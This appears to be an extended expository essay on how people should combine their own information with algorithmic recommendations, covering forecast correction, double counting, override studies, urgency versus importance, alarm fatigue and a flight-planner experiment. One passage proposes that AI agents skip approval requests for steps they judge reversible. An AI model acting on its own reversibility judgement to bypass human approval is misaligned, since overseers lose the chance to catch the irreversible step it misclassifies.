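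The same test works when she is unsure of the fact. If she has heard a rumour of a festival and gives it a probability p of being true, the correction is 40 × (p − 0.1), which exceeds 20 only when p is above 0.6.

A missing fact generally matters only if it could plausibly move the aid's estimate to the point where the reviewer would decide differently. Roadworks that keep away five customers could not do that, but several small facts together might, so she should add up their effects before dismissing them. She also needs the aid's estimate as a number, because a label such as "low risk" does not show how close a case is to the threshold.

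For a yes-or-no prediction, the aid's stated probability determines how strong a person's private information must be to justify overriding it. If an aid gives an answer a 60% probability, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so a new fact makes the opposite answer more likely only if the fact is more than 1.5 times as probable when the aid is wrong as when it is right. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and the fact must be more than 19 times as probable. A vague impression might therefore justify overriding the 60% prediction, but overriding the 95% prediction requires nearly decisive evidence.

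### Averaging the two estimates

People often average their own estimate with the aid's instead of working out a correction. With *naive advice weighting*, they use the same weight every time, whether or not they have private information. Suppose the baker always goes halfway between the software's forecast and her own guess:

| | Software's forecast | Baker's guess | Average | Right figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
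| Festival | 100 | 130 | 115 | 136 |
| No festival | 100 | 80 | 90 | 96 |

She bakes 21 loaves too few on the festival day and 6 too few on the ordinary one. With a festival, the right figure is higher than both estimates, so no average of the two can reach it. Her guess of 130 is made up of 90 for ordinary trade and 40 for the festival. The software predicts ordinary trade better than she does, and would put it at 96 if it were told there was no festival. Adding her 40 for the festival to the software's 96 gives the right figure, 136.

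On days without a festival, the right figure lies between her estimate and the software's, but she should give her own a weight of only 0.2. Any fixed weight that works on those days will make her rely too much on the software on festival days. Averaging is still a sensible way to reduce random error when two forecasters have similar information.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give its predictions a fixed weight, following them too closely when their own private information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

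People showed similar-looking behaviour in a different task. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants were then given an AI's prediction, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They changed their estimates most when the prediction contradicted a confident belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

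Fixed weighting would produce the large moves, because half of a large disagreement is more than half of a small one. A rule in which people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief fitted the averages better than a modified version of Bayes' rule did. But the experiment did not vary whether participants had information the AI lacked, so it cannot show whether they would have kept their own view when they had good reason to.

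### Telling people what the aid lacks

A reviewer can adjust for private information only if she knows which of her information the algorithm lacks. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave participants a list of the algorithm's inputs without explaining how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In the third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's and to depart from its prediction only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%.

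These are large improvements for such simple measures. If fixed weighting raises an error of 100 to between 120 and 161, eliminating it would cut the error by 17% to 38%, and both results fall within that range. However, they come from separate experiments, so the difference between 25% and 34% does not precisely measure what the extra instruction added.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* applies the same idea to forecasts in which an algorithm makes the final prediction. Companies usually ask an employee for a complete forecast and feed it into the algorithm. The paper proposes asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust for information it does not use. This leaves out the random error in the employee's estimate of everything else. Suppose the baker's estimates of ordinary trade are typically off by 15 loaves and her estimates of a festival's effect by 5. If the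 two errors are independent, her complete forecast is typically off by √(15² + 5²) ≈ 15.8 loaves, while her adjustment is off by only 5.

Experiments with students and online workers supported this argument. The advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, who has no random error to remove. It also shrinks as people become less consistent in judging the private information, so the method would help less if the baker had little idea how much difference a festival makes.

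An experiment on house prices had a less encouraging result. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the researchers withheld three from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. One group received no prompt about this, another read at the start which facts the model lacked, and a third read the same message and also saw a reminder beside every house. Everyone learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, and the results come from the other 12.

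The constant reminders led people to make predictions that more closely followed a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing facts. The change came from people with more experience of browsing homes, who otherwise relied more on their own reading of the facts. One experienced browser, who had seen only the opening message, said the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all" because they were missing information.

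The prompts did not clearly improve accuracy. In every group, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by an average of $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with the opening message and $20,226 with constant reminders. Chance could explain the $2,760 advantage of constant reminders over no prompts. Among less experienced participants, the opening message alone increased errors, perhaps because it made them distrust the model without helping them correct it. The effect was small, and the analysis did not account for the similarity among each person's 12 predictions, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

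An input list helped in one experiment, but prompts did little in the other. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompts did little because their participants could work out the importance of the missing facts without help. Participants had only eight facts to read and got immediate feedback on the practice houses. Across all the groups, 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Prompts may help more when a reviewer has hundreds of facts to search and seldom learns how a case turned out.

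Another difference that may matter is that every house came with all three missing facts, so people could use much the same approach each time. Giving private information a fixed weight does more damage when the information, like the baker's festival, is valuable in some cases and worthless in others. An input list helps people tell these cases apart.

The prompt's wording is a less convincing explanation. Participants read that they "may want to take this into consideration", with no guidance on how to do so. But the input list that cut error by 25% came without such guidance too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the feedback, the number of facts and the value of the private information within one task.

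Some professionals don't know what information their software has. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which staff at a child-abuse hotline were unsure of this and wanted the screen to make it clearer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The type of heating was a good predictor of price by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, because the other facts already conveyed most of the same information. Someone who made a large adjustment because the model lacked this fact would be counting the same evidence twice. Holstein and colleagues saw no sign of this, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants had little reason to adjust for it.

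Double counting can also happen when the person and the aid have the same evidence. Suppose half of the patients a doctor sees with certain symptoms have a disease. One patient has a blood test result that is four times as likely with the disease as without it. The doctor examines the patient and finds a sign that is six times as likely *without* the disease. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the odds of disease are 1 × 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, a probability of 40%.

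An AI given only the blood test result reports an 80% probability of disease, which is correct given that input. If the doctor has already counted the blood test but takes this report as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by four a second time and moves from 40% to 73%. If she treats patients whose probability is above 50%, she would have made a better decision without the AI. To count the blood test only once, she should start from the AI's odds of 4 to 1 and adjust only for her examination, which brings her back to 40%.

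Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when this kind of mistake makes an aid harmful. In their model, an aid's benefit equals the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. For someone who combines evidence perfectly the loss is zero, so extra information never makes her decisions worse on average. The model instead assumes that people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The result then depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

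- **Low overlap:** even a weak AI helps, because most of what it reports is new.
- **Medium overlap:** a weak AI makes decisions worse, but a stronger one adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting.
- **High overlap:** it is always better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI alone.

In all three situations, the AI alone eventually outperforms the assisted person if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at combining the evidence. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they show that this could happen but not how often.

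Some evidence suggests that radiologists make the assumed mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information and ignored the correlation between the two. These errors can partly offset each other, because underweighting the AI moves a radiologist's judgment too little, while ignoring the correlation double counts shared information and moves it too far.

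Kovach and colleagues report that a model with both errors described the radiologists better than 11 alternatives did. In their experiment with photographs, however, simpler rules worked better than that kind of model, so double counting may not describe how people generally use advice. The radiologist study concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

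### The case against human correction

Much of the evidence from practice also favours less human intervention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The courts could observe how defendants behaved only if they were released, so the comparison depends on statistical estimates of what detained defendants would have done.

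The remaining 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This fits the correction formula, in which the size of an adjustment depends on how much a fact changes the outcome, regardless of how vivid it is. But it does not justify letting every judge override freely, because the good overrides came from a small minority.

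Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose deciding in advance which cases a person should see. They ran an online experiment in which people classified statements as true or false with the help of an AI's stated probability. If the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true and its probabilities are reliable, following it will be right 95% of the time. If people who see that 95% are right only 90% of the time, the organisation should let the AI decide. If people do better than the AI on statements it rates at 55%, it should pass those statements to them. (The 90% is an invented figure.)

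People did worse than the AI when the AI was confident, so the best policy was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The researchers then tested five policies in a second stage of the experiment, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction.

The researchers traced the problem almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Unlike the radiologists, participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's predictions. This suggests that someone correcting for a missing input may overestimate the value of her private fact, even if she fully understands what the aid lacks.

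Better models strengthen the argument for automation. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would still assign people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

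These results apply less clearly to decisions in which people have information unavailable to the AI. An AI can be right in 95% of the cases it rates at 95% and still be unable to identify the other 5%. A reviewer may have a fact that identifies one of them, as the baker does on the day of a festival. Reviewers probably have few such opportunities when checking statements that anyone can look up. Amin and colleagues also point out that the method assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports, an assumption that typically fails when people and the AI draw on overlapping evidence. An organisation could automate high-confidence cases by default but allow staff to intervene when they have a specific fact strong enough to pass the threshold test.

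### Overrides in child protection

Child-protection staff regularly have facts that the software advising them lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records and not on what the caller says. For a time, a technical fault also set some inputs to zero, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff responded to errors in real cases, since no experimenter could ethically have planted such errors.

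Staff often made decisions that fitted the correct score better than the score on the screen. Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

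Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They still investigated most of the reports marked by mistake (57%, compared with 66% of all reports marked as mandatory).

The staff had two advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could look up the correct records on another system, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The results show that staff continued to use other information after they received the score, but not that they noticed the faulty scores or adjusted by the right amount. Even someone who always averaged her own judgement with the score would investigate more of the underrated families, because the records and the call would raise her own estimate.

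A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that such a score can help. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children from families reported to a county agency. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

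The score came mainly from the family's past contact with child-protection services and did not use the new allegation. Staff knew this, and their training included examples of what it meant. The law would require an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the score, even if the child had no history. A long history and a high score would not justify an investigation if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

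Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate within each range of scores, rather than investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Children they decided not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits afterwards than similar children in the comparison group, though this result was also borderline significant.

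The notes from team meetings suggest how the score helped. When it was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let staff give more attention to the current allegation, which the software could not assess. The score helped most in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty. It may also be that any score would have reminded staff to consider the family's history.

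The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated from the trial data that staff with the score would probably do better than the algorithm alone. Their advantage may have come partly from correcting the frame as well as the missing input. The score predicted removal from home, but the teams had to judge whether an investigation would help, and many children with high scores already had open cases or recent investigations.

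It is not clear why these workers did so much better than most of the bail judges. Grimon and Mills think the group discussions and the information that only the workers had may both have been crucial. The workers received a new account of the family's situation with every report and knew that the score did not include it. A judge who departs from an algorithm because a defendant makes a bad impression may have no comparable fact to add.

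## Telling urgent decisions from important ones

Working out a correction takes time, and an alarm or a countdown can convince a reviewer that she has none. Before she skips the check, she needs to know both how urgent the decision is and how important it is. *Urgency* is how soon the chance to act runs out, and *importance* is how much depends on acting well. For example, a parking meter with five minutes left is urgent but hardly important, while a medical check-up that might catch a cancer early is important but usually has no deadline.

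Urgency also depends on how long the action takes. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models that compare the time available with the time required, and notes that a time limit does not always create pressure. For example, someone with an hour to answer a two-minute question has no reason to hurry.

A reviewer can separate urgency from importance by asking three questions:

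- What do we lose if this waits an hour, or a day?
- Does the deadline come from the world or from the interface?
- What could we learn by waiting?

Some deadlines come from the situation, such as a patient's bleeding, while others are chosen by a designer, such as a dialog box that closes after sixty seconds. To tell them apart, the reviewer can ask what would happen one minute after the deadline. A deadline set by a rule can still matter, because missing a court's filing date may lose the case.

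People also imagine deadlines that nobody set. In *The Email Urgency Bias*, Giurge reports eight experiments with 4,004 people on non-urgent work emails that arrive outside normal hours. Recipients overestimated how quickly senders expected a reply.

### What an hour's delay costs

Suppose the manager of a small furniture factory has to choose a new timber supplier. The current one is expensive, so every eight-hour working day without a decision costs the factory $500, or $62.50 an hour. Her purchasing software also sends alerts about things like expiring discounts. Handling an alert takes her an hour and prevents a $20 loss, but only if she starts immediately.

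The alert is more urgent than the supplier decision, but she should ignore it. Dealing with it would save $20 but delay the decision by an hour, which costs $62.50, so the factory would end up $42.50 worse off. If the alert averted a $200 loss, dealing with it first would leave the factory $137.50 better off. In general, an alert should come first if it averts a loss greater than the cost of the delay it causes. At $62.50 an hour, a $20 alert should come first only if she can deal with it in about 19 minutes.

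Each of the $20 alerts delayed the decision by only an hour, but eight of them would fill her day, saving $160 and costing $500.

She has to choose between the two tasks only if they conflict. If the $200 alert stayed open until the evening and the supplier decision took three hours, she could make the decision first and still prevent the loss.

### When waiting for information pays

Waiting can also improve the decision itself. The general rule is to wait if

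(expected value of the best choice after the information arrives) − (expected value of the best choice now) > cost of waiting.

The first term is an average over everything the information might show. Information that could not change the choice is not worth waiting for.

Suppose the manager is deciding between suppliers A and B, and thinks A is 80% likely to be reliable. A reliable A would leave the factory $3,000 better off than B would, and an unreliable A would leave it $8,000 worse off. Choosing A today is therefore worth, on average, 0.8 × $3,000 − 0.2 × $8,000 = $800 more than choosing B. If one of A's former customers could tell her for certain whether A is reliable, she would choose A only if it was, and would do 0.8 × $3,000 = $2,400 better on average than by always choosing B. The information is therefore worth $2,400 − $800 = $1,600. If each day of delay costs $500, she should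 wait up to three days for it.

Less reliable information justifies a shorter wait. If the customer would know about only half of any serious problems, and would never invent one, the information is worth $800. That justifies waiting one day but not two.

Suppose the software displays a deadline of five o'clock today for A's offer, and the customer, who knows for certain, will not reply until tomorrow. If the deadline is real, the manager should accept A now, because waiting would leave her with B. If the offer will still be open tomorrow, waiting is worth $2,400 − $500 = $1,900, which is more than $800. If the probability that the offer will stay open is r, waiting is worth r × $2,400 − $500. This is more than $800 if r is above about 54%, so she can reasonably wait without being certain that the deadline is false.

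A deadline can do harm even if it doesn't fluster anyone. The economist Robert Sugden and two colleagues ran experiments on time-limited offers to shoppers. In the University of East Anglia's *Study shows shoppers reject offers made under time pressure* (2019), Sugden says that firms benefit from these offers mainly because the time limit stops people from comparing them with others in the market, rather than because people decide less rationally in a hurry. A calm reviewer who accepts a false deadline also loses the chance to compare alternatives.

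### The mere urgency effect

People sometimes choose an urgent task over a more valuable one even when they gain nothing by doing so. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) acknowledge in *The Mere Urgency Effect* that people often have good reasons to do urgent things first. Important tasks may be harder, urgent ones may pay off sooner and more certainly, and people may intend to do the important task afterwards.

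Their experiments compared tasks that differed in little except deadline and pay. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, describes one in which 124 people chose between two product-review tasks, one paying three chocolates and the other five. Without deadlines, almost everyone chose the five; the marketing newsletter Why We Buy reports that 13.3% chose the three. Another group had 10 minutes to complete one task and 24 hours to complete the other. A computer that supposedly assigned the rewards at random always gave the lower one to the task with the shorter deadline. In this group, 31% chose the three chocolates.

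If the two groups were the same size, the deadlines could plausibly have raised the share choosing the worse-paid task by about 3 to 32 percentage points. Most people still chose the larger reward, and those who didn't gave up only two chocolates. But the researchers found the same tendency with money. In one version, people could do only one of two identical tasks, one paying 12 cents and the other 16, and had ample time for either.

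Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the effect appeared across five experiments and was stronger in people who generally felt busy. Zhu describes it as "an illusion of expiration", in which people focus on how long they have for a task rather than on its payoff. In the Press Herald, she recommends thinking about outcomes before rushing into a decision. That advice fits her explanation because it directs attention back to the payoff.

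A later experiment in Wu's (2024) master's thesis, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found the opposite tendency. People played a game in which each task had a deadline and a point value, and they earned up to $1 depending on their points. The experiment, the second of two in the thesis, had 483 players. Those whose tasks were all the same length ordered them much more by value than by deadline. On average, their order had a correlation of 0.41 with a strict most-valuable-first order and 0.09 with a strict earliest-deadline-first order.

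They lost points when they put value first, so "do the important thing first" is not a safe rule either. Suppose one task is worth 100 points and due in an hour, another is worth 300 and due in two hours, and each takes an hour. Starting with the smaller task earns 400 points, while starting with the larger one earns only 300.

Wu's game was not a direct replication. Wu suggests that the chocolates and cents differed too little in value to hold people's attention, whereas the game's tasks were worth about 50 to 450 points. The game also told people to maximise their points, and its many tasks may have made any single deadline feel less pressing. Both results could be right if urgency influences people most when they choose between two isolated tasks with similar payoffs. Someone interrupted by an alert may be in a similar position, especially if the alert doesn't show what is at stake.

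Players in Wu's first experiment came close to the best possible score when they planned the whole order of tasks in advance instead of choosing one at a time. Wu had to exclude a larger share of the planners than of the other players from the analysis, so the planners who remained may have been unusually careful. But the method takes little effort. The factory manager could list the day's decisions, with each one's deadline and the loss from delaying it, before she opens any alerts.

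### How control rooms set priorities

Chemical plants and oil platforms have dealt with competing alarms for decades. The usual rule, according to the trade journal Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), is to set an alarm's priority by how severe the consequences could be and how much time there is to respond. A tank that will overflow with toxic liquid in ten minutes ranks above one that will overflow in six hours, and a water tank about to overflow might rank below both.

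This rule combines importance and urgency in a single label. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, by exida, a firm that teaches alarm management, defines priority as the "relative importance" of an alarm, assigned to indicate "the urgency of response". One label may be enough for an operator who only needs to know which alarm to handle next. But someone deciding whether there is time to check a recommendation needs to know the consequence and the deadline separately, because "high priority" could mean a disaster tomorrow or a minor problem in a minute.

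Priority labels are useful only if few alarms have the highest one. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommendations of EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, with figures from working plants:

| | Recommended | Petrochemical plants | Power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Low priority | 80% | 25% | 25% |
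| Medium priority | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| High priority | 5% | 35% | 35% |

About seven high-priority alarms would sound each day at the recommended levels, compared with 525 at the petrochemical levels, or one every two minutes and 45 seconds. In an engineering thesis, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms in a company's data averaged five to six times the standard limit.

Giving too many alarms high priority makes the label less informative. Suppose that 5% of alarms need immediate action and that designers give all of these high priority. If no other alarms have high priority, every high-priority alarm needs immediate action. If 35% of all alarms have high priority, only one in seven of those needs immediate action. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they accumulate. Tiredness may contribute, but operators also respond less because they have correctly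 learned from experience that most high-priority alarms can wait.

Ignoring alarms can have severe consequences. In 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. The Energy Institute reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident, or 12 a minute. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), operators are very likely to abandon an alarm system when it produces more than 10 alarms a minute. But it rates one alarm every five minutes as manageable in normal operation, and Longford's everyday rate was about one every four. The number of alarms therefore does not fully explain why operators ignored them on ordinary days. Perhaps too few of the alarms required action.

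Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Plants can find the worst alarms by counting how often each one sounds. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. After a review, the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%. Emerson, which sells control systems, advises plants to act when more than 15% of the alarms that sound are high priority.

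### Dismissed alerts and automatic approvals

Hospitals face the same problem with alerts about prescriptions, and often measure it by the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss. This rate doesn't measure whether doctors dismiss the right alerts. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts matter. One doctor acts on those five and dismisses the other 95. Another dismisses 95 at random, including nearly all of the five. Both have an override rate of 95%, but only the second is putting patients at risk. A very high rate does indicate a problem, because either most of the alerts were unnecessary or doctors are dismissing necessary ones. Reviewers can find out which by checking a sample of the dismissed alerts.

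AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails and editing files, create a similar problem when they ask a person to approve their next step. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, and three are for irreversible steps, such as a payment. If all 50 appear in the same kind of box, a person who has just approved many harmless steps has good reason to expect another, and may approve the payment without reading the amount.

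An agent could use the alarm principles to make fewer requests. A request is worth making if the person might refuse it and has enough time to find out whether she should. If she approves every request to open a file, she only learns to click "yes". The agent could take reversible steps without asking, list them for later review, and ask only about the three that nobody could reverse. But it may misjudge which steps are reversible and never ask her about the one that matters most. Regulators wrote these principles for industrial plants, so applying them to agents is an inference.

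Most approval requests are less urgent than they look. Waiting for an answer usually only leaves the agent idle, unless something outside the software, such as a closing market, sets a real deadline. The request could include that deadline and what the person would lose by missing it.

### AI advice under time pressure

A countdown can change how people use a decision aid's advice even when it doesn't reduce the time they have. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants had 20 minutes of logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

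Some participants saw two timers. One counted down the 20-minute session, and the other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds for each puzzle, turning orange near the end and red at zero. They could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out. The other participants had the same 20 minutes but no timers, so the timers added pressure without shortening the session.

Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 and raised the rate of agreement with wrong or inferior recommendations from 41% to 59%. Yet their average score only fell from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, where choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. Among people without an AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Relying on the AI seems to have prevented most of the harm from rushing, even though it led people to accept more bad advice.

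Whether the faster group did worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. At these average speeds, a person would finish about 16 puzzles without timers and 29 with them, for total scores of roughly 12 and 22. With timers, the person would gain about 9.5 more points and lose about 4 more. If leaving a puzzle unattempted does no harm, working slowly is better only if a lost point does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a gained point does good. That ratio is plausible for real patients, though perhaps not in an emergency room where the patients still waiting are getting worse.

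The effect of timers was less clear in an earlier experiment by the same team, in which 159 people worked with and without them in alternating five-minute blocks. People agreed with bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. But people who had worked with timers kept much of their faster pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike and suggests that turning off a countdown may not immediately undo its effect.

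Professionals under time pressure also rely more on an aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each session, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall and reduced the harm done by time pressure, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

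Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure. A moderate increase in frequency could easily have gone undetected, since 28 people and 20 images give 560 assisted estimates and therefore at most about 40 reversals.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether hurry increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. The effect may depend partly on which stage of the decision is rushed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarises research in which people relied more on an AI if they had little time to study the case beforehand, presumably because they had less chance to form their own view. Cutting the time *after* the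 advice appears may have the opposite effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's when they had longer to decide, perhaps because it takes time to be persuaded out of an answer already chosen.

The evidence on this later stage is mixed, because *From 911 to Hospital* also cites studies in which people agreed blindly less often when they had enough time after the advice. The two findings are compatible if people use the extra time to evaluate the advice, since they would then accept more good advice and less bad advice.

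People take longer when they know more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with an AI's help, and the high-stakes group took significantly longer than the low-stakes group. A false sense of urgency would be particularly harmful if it also distorted people's judgement of the stakes, but none of these experiments tested that directly. *Raising the Stakes* asked people how important the task was, but varied the stakes and not the deadline. Swaroop and colleagues varied the timers, but measured only speed, accuracy and agreement with the AI. Zhu and colleagues varied the deadlines, but had people choose between two tasks instead of checking a recommendation. A direct test would show people the same recommendation with and without a countdown, and ask how much they thought depended on it. Until that is tested, the extra agreement with bad advice may mean only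 that the timers made people hurry, even if they knew how little was at stake.

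## Choosing when and in what form people see the recommendation

A countdown is one of several things that someone else settles before the reviewer starts work. A hospital, an airline or a software vendor also decides when the recommendation appears and what it looks like, and the same calculation can lead people to different decisions depending on how they receive it. Whoever arranges the work has at least five choices to make:

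- Do people see the recommendation first, or form their own view first?
- Do they see one answer or several?
- Does the aid tell them what to do, or describe the situation?
- Does it propose a plan, or criticise theirs?
- Does it give reasons?

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 commercial flight hours, to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the same planner. Every version showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and worked out the fuel and arrival time for any route.

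In the simplest version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on waypoints. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the planner for the shortest route within them. The third had these tools and also suggested a route at the start of each case, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many chose the planner's route or, in Case 2, a route on the same side of the storm as the planner's. Pilots who drew their own routes never saw the planner's suggestions.

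| Case | Quality of the planner's choice | Drew their own | Could ask | Received one automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Better than the alternative | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | A matter of judgement | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1 every pilot went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own route kept further away from it. Drawing a route meant choosing each waypoint in turn, and at one of them the direct option ran close to the forecast edge of the storm. Pilots who had zoomed in there began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most of the others looked at the planner's whole route on a national map and saw nothing wrong with it. The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts,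 but they had overlooked the same risk themselves and did not realise that this effect would matter in Case 1.

The planner helped in Case 2. A southern detour ran into headwinds, but it looked attractive because the storm was smaller to the south. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went that way, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map.

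Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered storms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The automatic planner suggested a route that went east and passed between two severe storms that might grow and merge. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the narrow gap between them as safe. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion accepted it.

In Case 4, the planner's northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, while a southern route kept the aircraft clear of a storm drifting north-east. Pilots disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth the fuel, and the version they used made no clear difference.

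### How careful pilots accepted a poor route

Blind acceptance does not explain the results in Case 3, because nine of the ten pilots who received the eastern route automatically worked out at least one detailed alternative in another direction. Only five of those who drew their own routes did so, and only three of those who could ask for suggestions.

Several pilots in the automatic group plotted a western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the eastern one. They had not tested the eastern route as strictly, because its main danger was that the forecast might be wrong, and no map showed that. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

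For an auditor, a record of the alternatives considered is weak evidence that someone checked the recommendation well. A pilot can examine three routes and still hold two of them to a higher standard than the one the machine suggested. Listing the same criteria for every route, including what happens if the forecast is wrong, would address this mistake more directly.

The framing of the goal also contributed to the poor suggestion. By default, the planner was set to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it suggested the western route. A pilot could therefore have found the better option by loosening the goal, even though the planner still had no information about uncertainty.

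Pilots who drew their own routes still sometimes chose poor ones. One chose the eastern route without any suggestion because he picked each waypoint for its local advantages and never compared whole routes. Looking back, he preferred the western route. Another flew east around all the storms, which took 24% more fuel than the western route.

The groups were so small that a gap as wide as the one between 1 of 10 and 4 of 10 would appear about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference (p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test). Case 1 provides firmer evidence, because the gap between 2 of 10 and 9 of 10 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Nothing went wrong in Case 1, but the pilots' remarks as they worked point to the same neglect of uncertainty that made the Case 3 suggestion dangerous.

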